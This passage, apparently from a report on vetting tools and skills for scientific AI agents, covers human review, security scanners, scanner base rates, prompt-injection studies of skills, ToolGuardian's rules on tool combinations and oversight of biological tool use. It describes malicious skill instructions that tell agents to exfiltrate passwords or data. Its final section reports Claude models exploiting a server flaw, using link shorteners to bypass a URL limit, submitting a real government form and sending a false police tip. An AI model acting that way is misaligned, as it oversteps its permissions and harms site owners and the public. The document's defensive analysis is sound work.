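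This time the inspection finds nothing serious. A maintainer runs 13 tests. In one, the tool has to calculate the weight of blue copper sulfate crystals needed to make half a litre of solution at 0.1 moles per litre. The crystals contain water, and the correct answer, 12.48 grams, includes its weight. All 13 answers are right, and the maintainer accepts the tool.

In June the developers of another package, which the calculator uses to read chemical formulas, release a new version. The new version ignores everything after the dot in a formula, where chemists write the water. The student's code hasn't changed, but the calculator now recommends 7.98 grams of copper sulfate, which is 36% too little. It gives no error message, and its answer for table salt is still right.

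| Date | Formula package | Inspection | Tests | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Old version | Access key found | None | Blocked |
| 10 March | Old version | Nothing serious | 13 of 13 correct | Completed |
| 2 June | New version | No change to the code | None | Not run |
| 9 July | New version | No change to the code | 12 of 13 correct | Failed |
| 12 July | Old version, now fixed in the code | Nothing serious | 13 of 13 correct | Completed |

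A real library would probably lack the row for 2 June. In OpenTools, maintainers choose which tools to re-test and start the tests by hand, so the March result would stay on the card until somebody had a reason to doubt it. Here a user complains in July that a solution looks too pale. The maintainer repeats the tests, sees that only the package has changed, and asks the student to specify the old version in the code. This works only if the card gives the package's exact version, because "uses a formula package" would have been true both before and after the change.

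It also depends on somebody thinking to test copper sulfate. Users of OpenTools can submit test cases and choose how to score them, and the team reviews the cases before adding them. Contributors who write tests for their own tool will naturally think of the cases they wrote the program to handle, so reports from other users are valuable. An accepted report becomes a permanent test that the tool has to pass.

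The maintainers of ToolUniverse have automated some of this work. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.4* lists a weekly health check that calls the outside services and highlights any failures not already known. In the same release, the maintainers removed a group of tools because the European Bioinformatics Institute had withdrawn the service behind them. A weekly check works well for detecting this kind of failure, where a service stops responding.

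Plausible wrong answers are harder to notice. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.6* mentions a fault in the tools that search the FDA's reports of drug side effects. If a request included a setting the tools did not recognise, they returned an empty result without a warning. An agent could easily have concluded that a drug had no reported side effects. To find this fault, a tester would have to misspell a setting on purpose and check whether the tool gives a warning.

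### What the experiments measure

Dang and colleagues tested whether agents do better with the tools in OpenTools than with those in OctoTools, an earlier library. They used 15 sets of questions, covering subjects such as visual puzzles, mathematics, science and medicine, and tried three agent designs with one or two small OpenAI models. Average scores were higher with OpenTools in every combination. The paper's summary gives relative gains of 6% to 22%, although the smallest relative gain in the results is 4.9%. The absolute gains range from about 3.5 to 10 percentage points.

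The team attributes the improvement partly to better-quality tools, but the comparison cannot show this because OpenTools had 42 tools and OctoTools had 13. Some of the extra tools do specialised jobs, such as solving mazes, so an agent might score higher simply because it had a tool for the task. Comparing the same 42 tools before and after review would separate the effect of review from the effect of having more tools.

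For science questions, the results are weaker than the averages suggest. The stronger model, GPT-5-mini, scored 80.2% on them without tools and between 73.8% and 79.9% with OpenTools, depending on the agent's design. The tools helped most on GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks that require looking things up, where one design improved from 53.9% to 66.1%. Many of the science questions resemble exam questions, which a good model can answer from memory, so they are a poor test of tools for research.

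None of these experiments measures safety. Dang and colleagues do not report how many unsafe tools the process catches, how many harmless ones it rejects, or how often maintainers disagree with the scanners.

Researchers could test the review directly without much difficulty. They would write 60 tools with known faults, some in security and some in accuracy, and mix them with ordinary submissions. The maintainers would agree to the test beforehand but would not know which tools were planted. If the maintainers accepted none of the 60, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar faulty tools would get through. The researchers could also count how many good tools the maintainers rejected. Without such a test, the best argument for OpenTools is that its review steps are sensible and its records make mistakes easier to trace.

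### Where human acceptance becomes the bottleneck

The time that maintainers need depends on old tools as well as new ones:

*hours per month = new tools × hours per review + existing tools × share that change × hours per re-test*

ToolUniverse grew from 211 tools to about 1,250 in at most 18 months, an average of at least 58 new tools a month. If each review took half an hour, reviewing the new tools would take 29 hours a month. If a tenth of the existing tools changed each month and each re-test took half an hour, re-testing would take another 62 hours. Together, this would be about 60% of one full-time job. The time spent on re-tests would keep rising as the library grew, even if the number of new tools each month stayed the same.

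Human review can therefore keep up with a library that people build by hand, but not with automatic conversion at full speed. A single copy of ToolRosella, running continuously at 7.2 minutes per repository, could attempt 200 repositories a day. With a success rate of 61.5% and 13 tools per repository, it would produce about 1,600 tools a day. Reviewing each day's output would take 800 hours, or more than five months of work for one person. Scientists need far fewer new tools than that, but a backlog would build up even at a small fraction of that rate.

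NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.2* lists a single round of about 250 fixes, more than 200 of which regenerated the descriptions of tools' inputs and outputs. People are bad at reading 200 nearly identical changes one by one. The notes for this release and the other three cited here list the same account for every change. Other people may have reviewed the changes, but the library seems to depend heavily on one person.

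Maintainers who fall behind can let the queue grow or spend less time on each tool. Spending less time is worse, because the card would still show that a human had accepted the tool. As with the pathologists who use AIM-NASH, a record of how often maintainers reject a tool would help users judge how much to trust an acceptance.

Maintainers can reduce the work of reviewing tools while still leaving the decision to a person. For the 152 drug-label tools in ToolUniverse, for example, a maintainer could review the shared code once and then test a few of the tools. Re-tests could run automatically, with a person looking only at results that had changed. Maintainers could also let simple, low-risk tools through after automatic checks and read a random sample of them. How many tools they can safely let through this way depends on how often the scanners miss something and on what an agent could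 do by combining several harmless-looking tools.

Half an hour may not be enough for the remaining tools, because a review requires knowledge of both programming and the relevant science. A programmer would spot the access key in the student's calculator but might not know that copper sulfate crystals contain water, while a chemist would know about the water but might overlook the key. OpenTools could ask a different person to approve each part. This would improve the reviews, but tools would wait longer for approval.

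## K-Dense: scanning every skill in a scientific library

OpenTools scans each tool and then asks a maintainer to decide. K-Dense, a company in Palo Alto that sells an AI research platform, relies more on the scan. It maintains a large open library of skills for scientists and runs an automated security scanner over all of them about once a week. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as analysing gene activity or planning an experiment.

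K-Dense publishes the results. On 10 April 2026 the scanner produced 836 findings in 134 skills, and the report marked 100 of them as safe. The other 34 skills, about a quarter of the library, failed, though many of the warnings may be false.

### What a skill contains

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the library as of late August, when it had grown to 163 skills. The main part of each skill is a text file of instructions for the agent. The skill on experimental design, for example, explains that 100 cells from each of three mice make a sample of three, not 300. At first the agent sees only a short description of each installed skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens further reference documents only if the instructions point to them. Of the 163 skills, 105 also include scripts, mostly in Python.

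K-Dense's *Security in the Science Agent Era*, a guide for laboratories, explains why skills need more care than ordinary software. A malicious author can put harmful code in a script, but can also write harmful instructions, which an agent tends to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent will often run an odd command that a person following a tutorial could stop and question. The agent may also have access to patient records or laboratory database passwords.

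K-Dense advises users to read every file in a skill before installing it, and estimates that this takes five to ten minutes. That looks too low for the current library. The median skill, including its reference documents, contains roughly 11,000 words (about 15,000 tokens). Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 45 minutes, and reading the scripts as well would take longer still. A laboratory that installed 15 skills, which K-Dense suggests is enough for most, would need about 11 hours to read their documentation. Reading the documentation for the whole library would take around 150 hours, and K-Dense publishes nearly ten releases a month.

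Few users will do all this reading, so they depend on K-Dense's own checks. The company usually has a language model draft a skill, then reviews the text by hand and tests the basic steps where it can. But 32 of the 163 skills do not list K-Dense as their author, and outside contributions may get less review. The project's README, *Scientific Agent Skills*, warns that a small team cannot guarantee an exhaustive review of every skill, and it leaves the final decision to the user.

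### How the scanner works

To scan its skills, K-Dense uses a free program from Cisco, the networking company. Cisco AI Defense's *Skill Scanner* describes how the program combines several methods. An invented skill called TideTable can illustrate them. It looks up tide times for marine biologists, but one of its scripts also collects the passwords saved on the user's computer and sends them to an unknown website.

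Pattern matching compares each file with a list of known warning signs, such as code that reads passwords or text that tells an agent to ignore earlier instructions. It is fast and would probably flag TideTable. It could also flag a legitimate skill that reads a password to log in to a database, because the two scripts contain similar lines.

Tracing data through the code shows more clearly what a script does. If TideTable's script copies a password into a variable called "station" and adds it to a request for tide times, the scanner can follow the password from the file to the website. The scanner traces data only through Python programs and chains of shell commands, but K-Dense's library contains very little other code.

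A language model then analyses the meaning of the instructions and scripts. It might flag a program for tide times that reads passwords without needing them, or an instruction for the agent to hide something from the user. The model's results can vary between runs, so users can repeat the analysis several times and keep only the findings that appear in most runs. They can also add another analyser that tries to remove false alarms from the combined results.

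According to Cisco's documentation, the language model reads the main instruction file and the scripts. Cisco does not list reference documents for this analysis, and they make up 83.7% of the documentation in K-Dense's library. The pattern matcher covers all files, but a laboratory that handles sensitive data should still have someone read the reference documents.

A scan with no findings means only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns. In Cisco AI Defense's words, "It does not guarantee that a skill is secure, benign, or free of vulnerabilities." Malicious skills can also evade scanners, as *MalSkillBench* (2026) found in its tests.

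None of these methods checks the science. If the skill on experimental design wrongly said that 100 cells from each of three mice made a sample of 300, a security scanner would have no reason to flag the error. Kassis and colleagues report no test of whether the skills improve an agent's scientific work. An outside registry, Tessl's *scientific-agent-skills*, lists security and evaluation results separately. Its entry for a skill that analyses carbon isotopes shows a clean security scan of one version, but also shows that nobody has run any evaluation scenarios.

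### What the scans found

Cult of Claude's *Security Scan Report* (2026) reproduces the April results. A later report from K-Dense's own repository is dated 18 May, and GearScope's *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a software review, quotes its totals:

| | 10 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 134 | 138 |
| All findings | 836 | 856 |
| Critical findings | 32 | 68 |
| High-severity findings | 50 | 18 |
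| Skills with at least one critical finding | 15 | 20 |
| Other skills not marked safe | 19 | 11 |
| Skills marked safe | 100 | 107 |

The "32 critical" in the April report refers to findings, which came from only 15 skills. Another 19 skills had at least one high-severity finding but no critical ones. The report marked all skills except these 34 as safe, so "safe" means that a skill had no findings worse than medium severity. The open-notebook skill had 18 findings and still counted as safe.

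These totals are easy to misread. GearScope's reviewer writes that 107 of the 138 skills failed the May scan, but the review's own quote from the report gives 107 as the number of safe skills.

The number of critical findings more than doubled between April and May, but critical and high-severity findings together rose only from 82 to 86, so much of the change may be in how the scanner rated problems. For example, clinical-decision-support went from a medium rating in April, which counted as safe, to a critical one in May. Someone may have changed the skill, Cisco may have changed the rules, or the language model may have judged the same text differently. The April table lists each skill's name but not its version, so readers can't tell which. An OpenTools record would include the version as well as the findings.

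Some findings describe things a scientific skill has to do. GearScope found warnings in the May report about programs that read a user's settings and then contact a website. A skill that uses a private key to search a database does this. In April the database-lookup skill had 36 findings, more than any other skill with a medium rating or worse, but it also covers 78 databases. Another warning in May was that zarr-python imitates the name of a well-known software project. The skill teaches agents to use that project's software, so the name is appropriate.

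Kassis and colleagues measured one of the scanner's rules more carefully. The rule looks for pairs of skills with complementary descriptions, and it flagged 301 of the 13,203 possible pairs. It relies on shared function words, which appear in almost any description, so the flagged pairs were barely more alike than the rest. It flagged none of the 20 most similar pairs, while choosing 301 pairs at random would have caught about 0.5 of them on average. The rule therefore seems to be of little use for finding skills that an agent might confuse, although that may not be its purpose.

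Two scanners can also find the same text and disagree about whether it matters. On 15 March 2026, both checked a skill for scikit-bio, a biology software package, in another library. The skill told agents to recommend K-Dense's paid platform for complicated work. Snyk's *scikit-bio* (2026) called this prompt injection and rated the skill critical, because the advertisement was unrelated to the skill's stated purpose. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *scikit-bio* (2026) treated it as harmless promotion and rated the skill safe. More accurate detection would not settle this disagreement, so a laboratory has to decide whether it wants its agents to read advertisements.

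### What happened to the flagged skills

K-Dense had only recently started publishing scans when it announced in a newsletter on 17 April that it now ran the scanner both on its own computers and automatically on GitHub, where it keeps the library (K-Dense, 2026). The company says in its README that it tries to "address security gaps as they arise". According to GearScope, the May report also includes suggested fixes for the problems in each skill.

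A skill can stay in the library after receiving a critical rating. The infographics and scientific-schematics skills, which make diagrams, each had 12 findings and a critical rating in April, and both were still in the August release. The scientific-writing skill was also in that release, despite a critical rating in May. It appears in 26 of the 46 example workflows that K-Dense provides to show users how to combine skills.

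K-Dense may have fixed these skills, or reviewed the findings and decided that they were false alarms. But a user who sees only a rating and a later release can't tell whether either happened or nobody looked at the findings. K-Dense could help by publishing a decision next to each serious finding, such as "fixed in this version" or "needed to contact the database", with the name of the person who made it.

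Cisco's scanner has a stricter option that blocks a release when any finding reaches a chosen severity. If K-Dense had applied it to high and critical findings in April, it would have had to repair, remove or make an exception for 34 skills before releasing the full library. That would be reasonable if most of the 34 were dangerous, but a waste of time if most of the warnings were false. K-Dense's guide calls a bad scan result "a very strong signal". How strong it is depends on the scanner's error rates and on how many of the skills are unsafe.

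### Why most flagged tools can be safe

Suppose a library has 1,000 tools, of which 20 are unsafe. A scanner catches 90% of the unsafe tools and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tools | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe tools | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All tools | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The scanner makes the right decision about 90% of the time, yet only 18 of the 116 tools it flags are unsafe, or about one in six. There are so many safe tools that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the unsafe tools do. In general, if *p* is the share of tools that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe tools that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of safe tools that it wrongly flags, then:

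*share of flagged tools that are unsafe = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

If 260 of the 1,000 tools were unsafe instead of 20, the same scanner would flag 308 tools, and 76% of those would be unsafe, so a flag would be much stronger evidence that a tool is unsafe. A pass would be weaker evidence of safety, because 26 of the 692 tools that passed would be unsafe, or nearly 4%, compared with 0.2% in the first case.

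The scanner is useful even when most of its flags are wrong. At half an hour per tool, a person would need 500 hours to review all 1,000 tools but only 58 hours to review the 116 that the scanner flagged. If people rejected every flagged tool without reviewing it, they would lose 98 good tools to get rid of 18 bad ones. Reviewers may also become careless after seeing so many false alarms and dismiss some of the 18 bad tools.

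Developers often add a second automatic check to remove false alarms. Suppose a second scanner with the same error rates examines only the 116 flagged tools, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about 16 of the 18 unsafe tools and 10 of the 98 safe ones. Reviewers would then have 26 tools to examine, and more than half would be unsafe. But the two scanners together would miss four unsafe tools instead of two. If both scanners made similar mistakes, for instance because they used the same language model, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

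Trend Micro, a security company, used a series of AI agents in this way when it checked about 19,000 MCP servers. The sweep began with 17,558 flags, and a second agent cut them to just over 15,000. A third agent kept only 438 of a sample of 2,287 flags, or 19%. If the sample was typical, it would have kept about 2,900 of the 15,000, and reviewing those at half an hour each would take 1,450 hours.

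The large cut suggests that most of the original flags were false alarms, but the third agent could also have rejected real problems. Someone would have to check a sample of the rejected flags to find out. Kraishan's manual review of MCP servers showed that the false-alarm rate can vary widely between types of flaw, so a single rate for a whole scanner can mislead. K-Dense could help users more by publishing a rate for each rule, so that they know which warnings to take seriously.

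### How common unsafe skills are

The calculation requires a realistic figure for the share of unsafe skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), one of the first large surveys to measure this, collected 42,447 skills from two online marketplaces and analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these, or about 8,100 skills.

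That is close to the 25.4% of K-Dense's skills that did not count as safe in April, but probably by coincidence. The two teams used different scanners and rules for what counts as a problem. K-Dense's library is also unusual in that about 64% of its skills include scripts, compared with 11.5% in the marketplaces. The marketplace survey found vulnerabilities markedly more often in skills with scripts, but K-Dense wrote most of its own skills and reviews the contributions it accepts, which marketplaces mostly do not do.

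A skill can also be vulnerable without being malicious. For example, an honest author might tell an agent to install the latest version of a package instead of a specific one. An attacker who took over the package could then reach everyone who uses the skill. The 26.1% also comes from automated detection, so it includes some false alarms and leaves out whatever the software missed.

A smaller study, *SkillAudit* (2026), reported a lower figure using a different threshold. It gave 226 skills a security score out of 100. The scan found at least one issue in 43.4% of them, and the rest got full marks. Only 17 skills, or 7.5%, scored below 80, the level below which the study recommends further review before use. A percentage of unsafe skills is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with how serious a problem had to be to count.

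### The same skill in different agents

A scanner assesses the files in a skill, but the harm they cause depends partly on which language model reads them. A script that steals passwords does the same thing whichever model runs it, but harmful instructions have no effect unless a model follows them. If a skill tells an agent to copy the user's data to an outside address, one model might obey, another might ask the user for permission, and a third might refuse.

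*BioSkillSafety* tested this in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. The researchers tried 13 attack cases, in areas such as genomics and clinical data, with 11 models and three real libraries of skills. All three libraries had consistent vulnerabilities. Safety also varied significantly from model to model, so a laboratory that tests a skill with one model cannot assume that the result holds for another.

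The experiment was fairly small. The researchers report 429 trials, which equals 13 cases times 11 models times three libraries, so they seem to have run each combination once. Each model therefore had only 39 trials. If a model failed 13 of them, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 49%, even if the trials were independent. So 39 trials are enough to separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but not to rank models that performed similarly. A model can also behave differently when given the same request again, and a single run would not show this.

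*SkillAudit* found the same dependence from the other direction. The researchers took one set of findings from their scan and ran the skills in three agents to see whether each suspected problem really occurred:

| Agent | Language model | Share of findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% |
| Codex | GPT-5.1 | 37% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 53% |

If the researchers had used only Claude Code, they might have dismissed more than three quarters of the scanner's findings as false alarms, compared with fewer than half if they had used only GPT-5.4. Both GPT models ran in the same program, Codex, and the newer one confirmed more of the problems. It may have been better at following the skill's instructions, including the harmful ones. A model update can therefore make a skill more dangerous even when the skill itself hasn't changed.

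The program around the model also affects safety, because it controls how much of a skill the model sees and which actions need the user's permission. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) built 155 attack cases from 47 ordinary tasks. In each case, the user asks for something harmless and the danger comes from the skill's own material. The results suggest that unsafe behaviour can come from the model or from how the surrounding program handles skills. A model that refuses requests from malicious users may still follow a malicious skill, because the skill appears to help with a legitimate task.

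These tests measure how agents respond to an attack, not how often they will encounter one. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) notes that most earlier tests of attacks through skills used constructed examples instead of risky skills that people had published. A high failure rate in such a test is a good reason to restrict what an agent can do, but it cannot be combined with the 26.1% from the marketplaces to estimate how many users will be harmed.

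A skill's test record should therefore name the version of the skill, the agent program and the model. Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether different agents find, select and run the skills in the same way. Testing 163 skills with 11 models would mean testing 1,793 pairs, before counting different agent programs or new releases. K-Dense could scan the files of every skill, since the same scan is relevant to all users, and run tests only for skills with scripts or serious findings, in the few agents that most of its users have. Laboratories with an unusual agent would have to run their own tests, preferably on a computer that holds no real passwords or patient data.

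## Approved tools used together by an agent

OpenTools and K-Dense check one program or skill at a time. But an agent may call a dozen tools in one task and pass the output of one to the next, and two tools that are safe separately can do harm together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives a simple example and describes a system for catching such cases.

### How two safe tools can leak data

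The first tool in the example searches a database and returns records, and the second updates project pages on GitHub. A hospital laboratory might use the first to look up people in a clinical trial and the second to tell colleagues elsewhere how the trial is going. If a researcher asks the agent to post a progress report, the agent could read the participants' records and copy some of them onto the project page, even though both tools worked correctly and nobody attacked the laboratory.

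ToolGuardian vets each tool before an agent may use it. In the example, the vetting rule amounts to this:

*reject tool T if S(T) and N(T)*

S(T) means that the tool reads sensitive data, and N(T) means that it sends data to an outside service.

| What the agent has | Reads sensitive data | Sends data out | Result of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | Yes | No | Admit |
| GitHub updater | No | Yes | Admit |
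| Database search with a hidden upload | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Database search and GitHub updater | Yes, with the first | Yes, with the second | Each admitted separately |

The rule correctly rejects the tool in the third row, a malicious version of the database search that secretly uploads what it finds. It approves the two safe tools because neither meets both conditions for rejection. An agent with both of these tools can do everything the malicious tool can, but the rule applies only to individual tools, not to combinations.

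Changing "and" to "or" would close the gap by rejecting both tools. It would also reject most of what makes an agent useful, since a laboratory needs to look things up and to communicate. ToolGuardian instead has a second check, which runs when the agent calls a tool:

*block if call i comes before call j, and S(i), and N(j), and the task has no exception for this transfer*

The order matters because an agent that updates the project page before reading the database leaks nothing, as long as it posts nothing more. The exception is when the user wants to send the data, such as when uploading a diagnostic report to a program's maintainers.

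Ravindran and Deochake write these rules in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the developer states conditions and software works out what follows from them. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule caused it. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that a wrong or missing rule will still produce wrong decisions.

### Why nobody can test every combination

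A library of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs:

| Tools | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 455 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 1,250 (ToolUniverse) | 780,625 | 324,740,000 |

Reviewing the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 tools at half an hour each would take almost 250,000 hours, or about 139 person-years. Reviewing each tool individually at the same rate would take 500 hours. If the order of the calls matters, there are twice as many pairs to consider and six times as many groups of three. Updates add to the work, because if a tenth of the tools changed in a month, about 95,000 pairs would include at least one changed tool.

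Most of these pairs are harmless, and a small set of tools is manageable. A laboratory that installed 15 skills, as K-Dense suggests, would have 105 pairs, and someone who knew the skills could quickly dismiss most of them. Checking pairs is harder when an agent can pick any tool from a large library during a task, because the laboratory doesn't know in advance which tools the agent will combine.

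### Labels instead of pairs

ToolGuardian avoids the need to check every combination of tools separately by giving each tool a few labels, such as "reads database records" or "changes something on an outside service", and basing its rules on those labels. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tools read sensitive data and another 200 send data out. One rule covers all 20,000 pairs between the two groups. Somebody still has to label all 1,000 tools, but adding a new tool means labeling only that tool, whatever the size of the library.

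A single mistake also affects many pairings. If a reviewer fails to notice that one of the 200 tools sends data out, the rule won't cover that tool's pairings with any of the 100 readers.

A label can also be accurate but too coarse. One tool in ToolGuardian's tests looks up the weather from an outside service. If its only label were "uses the network", the rule might stop an agent that had read a participant's record from checking the weather for the appointment. The blocking rule in the example avoids this by counting only tools that change something on the outside service, as the GitHub updater does. But a lookup can also leak data if the agent includes the participant's name in the search. Finer labels would help, but they would require more rules. Ten labels form 100 ordered pairs, counting a label paired with itself, and 50 form 2,500.

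Labels work worst for general-purpose tools. A program that runs any code the agent writes can read files, change them and contact outside services, so it needs nearly every label and triggers nearly every rule. Labels on tools also don't show what data the agent has at a given moment. For example, the same tool could retrieve the average age of 500 participants or a list of their names from the same database.

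### How well the vetting worked

Ravindran and Deochake tested the vetting system on 16 tools. Eight were safe, and the other eight were malicious versions of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions. The system had to label each tool from the evidence available and then decide whether to admit it. The researchers added evidence in four stages: the tool's own description, a record of what it asked the operating system to do, the effects they observed when they ran it with imitation outside services, and its source code.

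| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Safe tools rejected (of 8) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| With operating-system record | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| With observed effects | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| With source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

Judging the tools by their descriptions alone worked no better than chance. Running the tools helped most. Reading the code exposed one more malicious tool but also revealed powerful functions in legitimate ones. For instance, the system rejected a harmless program for controlling a computer's terminal because the program could start other programs and capture the screen.

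The 88% overstates how well the system performed, because the scoring counts a tool as admitted even if the system restricts what it may do. At that stage, the system fully trusted none of the ten tools it admitted. It restricted all eight safe tools, and it let in two malicious tools with a restriction or a warning instead of rejecting them. The full policy is more cautious than the worked example, which uses shortened rules and admits both of its tools outright.

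The test included only eight malicious tools, so its results are also imprecise. Rejecting six of the eight is compatible with a true detection rate between about 41% and 93%. Malicious tools made up half of those tested, a far higher share than in an ordinary library, where most of the restrictions would apply to safe tools.

The researchers compared the logic rules with two other ways of making the decision: a hand-written risk score and a language model that read the same labels. All three did equally well with the observed effects. Once the source code was included, the risk score rejected all eight malicious tools, but also five of the safe ones.

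For the second check, on tool calls, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. All three methods made the right decision every time, but this is weak evidence because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. In a more informative follow-up test, they removed the rules about combinations from the risk-score version. It still judged all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four unsafe workflows. Checking each step separately missed these workflows, even with detailed and accurate information about every tool.

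The scenarios were short, whereas in a real project an agent might read a record on Monday, summarise it in a file on Tuesday and attach the file to an email on Friday. To catch that, the system would have to track where the file's contents came from, which Ravindran and Deochake leave to future work.

### When the combination is a new ability

Writing a rule against data leaks is fairly easy because the dangerous route is known in advance. In biology, the worry is that an agent and a tool together might be able to do something that neither can do alone. The Frontier Model Forum argued in July 2026 that combining them may create "capabilities that are not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation".

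It describes two ways this could happen. An agent could help people with less training use existing tools by choosing a suitable one, preparing the inputs and interpreting the output. An agent could also help experts do more than they could alone by coordinating several tools and improving a design over many rounds. The first does not require any advance in biology. A protein-design program might seem low-risk because only specialists can run it, and a language model might seem low-risk because it designs proteins badly. Even if both assessments are right, they may not cover the risk that the model could run the program for someone who isn't a specialist.

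The Forum drew on conversations with experts for its brief and calls the findings preliminary. Most of the brief's claims are about what agents "may" do. It focuses on tools for design and engineering and leaves out the many that only analyse data. The Forum's members are AI companies, which know the agents well but have an interest in how responsibility is divided between themselves and tool developers.

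In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, four closed and three with open weights, on choosing a tool and on operating one.

For the first part, the team wrote 61 questions. In 32 of them, the agent had to name a tool for a general function, such as designing a protein. The other 29 described a specific design goal that carried some risk. The agents answered each question with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from, and the team ran everything three times. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the general questions when they had the list. On the specific questions, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals caused part of the drop, but models that rarely refused also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the added detail may not be the only reason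 for the lower scores.

For the second part, the agents had to operate ESM3 and EVEscape, two programs that the Global Risk Index had rated high priority. EVEscape predicts how viruses may evolve to escape immunity. The researchers installed both programs beforehand and gave each agent ten attempts at every version of a task. Most participating agents could complete the tasks, but not every time. They usually chose a sensible approach, but a single mistake in handling data often spoiled the result. Giving them more biological background did not reliably help.

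The open-weight models rarely refused anything, while the closed models refused much more often or had filters that stopped them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly did not carry out the tasks that involved viral proteins. As with K-Dense's skills, a tool's safety depended partly on which language model used it.

These results support the Forum's first concern better than its second. An agent can take over some work that once required a specialist, but the study had no human comparison group, so it does not show how much an agent would help a beginner. The team used each program separately and did not check whether any of the designs would function, so the study cannot show what an agent might achieve by combining several tools. The study probably understates what current agents can do, because the models all date from April 2026 or earlier and nobody could give them follow-up instructions,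 which might have corrected the slips.

### Who would check the combinations

The Frontier Model Forum considers safeguards inside single tools unlikely to be sufficient on their own. It discusses several measures that apply to the agent, the workflow or the physical product instead:

| Measure | Who would do most of the work | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating whole workflows | AI companies and independent testers | Workflows that nobody thought to test |
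| Authorisation for higher-risk steps | The organisation that runs the agent | Steps wrongly classed as low-risk |
| Logging of tool calls | The company or laboratory that hosts the agent | Agents on a user's own computer |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Harm that doesn't involve ordering DNA |

A university group that publishes a protein model cannot know which agents will call it or what other tools they will have. AI companies are better placed to run workflow evaluations, because they have the strongest agents and can test them before release. One such evaluation, the benchmark *ABC-Bench*, measures whether agents can complete biological tasks on a computer from start to finish. Another, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tests how well an agent uses several specialised models, including ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold 3, in one protein-design workflow. Testers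 can cover only a tiny share of possible workflows, so they must choose a few that represent the most serious risks. That choice depends on the same uncertain judgements as the Global Risk Index.

Authorisation doesn't require anyone to foresee the whole workflow. ToolGuardian only allows or blocks a call, but an organisation could set up its software to pause the agent at a risky step and ask a person. The staff time this takes depends on how often the software asks. If a research institute ran 50 agents that each made 400 tool calls a day, and 1% of the calls went to a person, that person would have 200 requests a day to answer, or nearly seven hours of work at two minutes each. At 10%, the institute would need about eight people, who would probably start approving requests without reading them.

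Logging causes less delay because nobody has to wait for an answer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that monitoring an agent differs from monitoring a chatbot, since the warning signs may be spread over tool calls, code and data access and may not appear in any single exchange. In the hospital example, the log would show a database search followed by an update to a public page. But unless software reads the log as the agent works, nobody would notice until the records were online. The log might also contain copies of the records, so the hospital would have to protect it.

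DNA screening is the only one of the four that works the same way whatever software someone has used. A company compares each order with sequences of concern before making the DNA, and it doesn't need to know how many tools, if any, the customer used to design the sequence. According to the Forum, upgraded screening software can detect some sequences that AI has altered, but companies will have to keep updating it as design methods improve. Governments also have a role, because a company that screens carefully cannot stop a customer from going to one that doesn't. A June 2026 open letter that the Forum cites calls for mandatory screening.

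An ordinary laboratory's practical options are mostly authorisation and logging, since it can set up both itself. They don't require a list of all dangerous combinations, but someone has to label the tools well enough to tell which calls deserve attention.

### Tests of whole agents can cause harm

Testers can only find out how an agent combines tools by letting it use them. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies and that the real-world impact was minimal.

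Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a university's public analysis tool for ordinary scientific work. The model found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. In another case, several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of the web addresses they could open, which Anthropic had set to block unwanted actions. Anthropic's web tool and the link shorteners each worked as intended, so reviewers checking either one would have found nothing wrong.

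Precautions also failed. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy did not load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police system marked it as spam, but the department objected that Anthropic had taken two months to notice and report it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to tell the affected parties about such incidents.

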